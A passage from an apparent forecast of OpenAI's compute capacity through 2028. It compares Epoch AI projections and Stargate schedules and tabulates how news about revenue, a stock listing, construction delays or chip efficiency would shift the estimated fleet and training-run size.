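Epoch AI projected in April 2026 that the American Stargate sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029. The middle case puts OpenAI's whole fleet at 9.8 GW at the end of 2028, which fits that projection only if much of the Stargate capacity arrives at the last moment or OpenAI gives up some of its other rentals. Stargate's schedule is therefore another reason to think that money will limit OpenAI more than construction will in late 2028.

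In Epoch AI's 2025 extrapolation, the largest training run uses around 2.5 million H100e by late 2027. This is 2.5 times the middle case and ten times what Astra used. Nesov's newest estimate for a 2028 model is 2e28 FLOP, which is higher than the single-site result of 1.2e28 FLOP and close to the multi-site result.

### What should change the estimate in 2027

The formulas also show how much each piece of news should matter. The changes below are to the middle case.

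| Observation | Change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reports 4 GW for the end of 2026 | Fleet on 1 January 2028 falls from 9.6 million to 9.2 million H100e |
| Annual revenue is above or below $73 billion in June 2027 | Each $10 billion that persists changes the fleet at the end of 2028 by 1.3 million |
| OpenAI raises $100 billion in a stock market listing and spends it over two years | Fleet at the end of 2028 rises by 6 million |
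| New contracts cost $22 billion per gigawatt a year | Fleet at the end of 2028 falls to 14 million |
| The first Rubin buildings provide 10% more or fewer H100e per gigawatt than expected | Fleet at the end of 2028 changes by 7% |
| Construction falls another year behind | Fleet at the end of 2028 falls to 12 million |
| Stargate UAE and Milam both look unlikely to be ready by September 2028 | Largest single-site run in 2028 falls to 6e27 FLOP |
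| OpenAI's next flagship run again uses about 250,000 H100e | Halve the middle estimate for the training run |

Revenue is the most useful of these because reports appear several times a year. The $73 billion for June 2027 assumes steady growth from $50 billion in November 2026 to $100 billion in January 2028. If OpenAI's revenue is still $50–55 billion in June, the low case becomes the better central estimate. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, and its size could be the largest single surprise in either direction.

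Each piece of news should change only one input to the projection. If Oracle postpones a site because OpenAI can't pay for it, reducing projected revenue and also delaying the construction schedule would count the same problem twice. A new deal that names no site and no date before the end of 2028 should not change the estimate.
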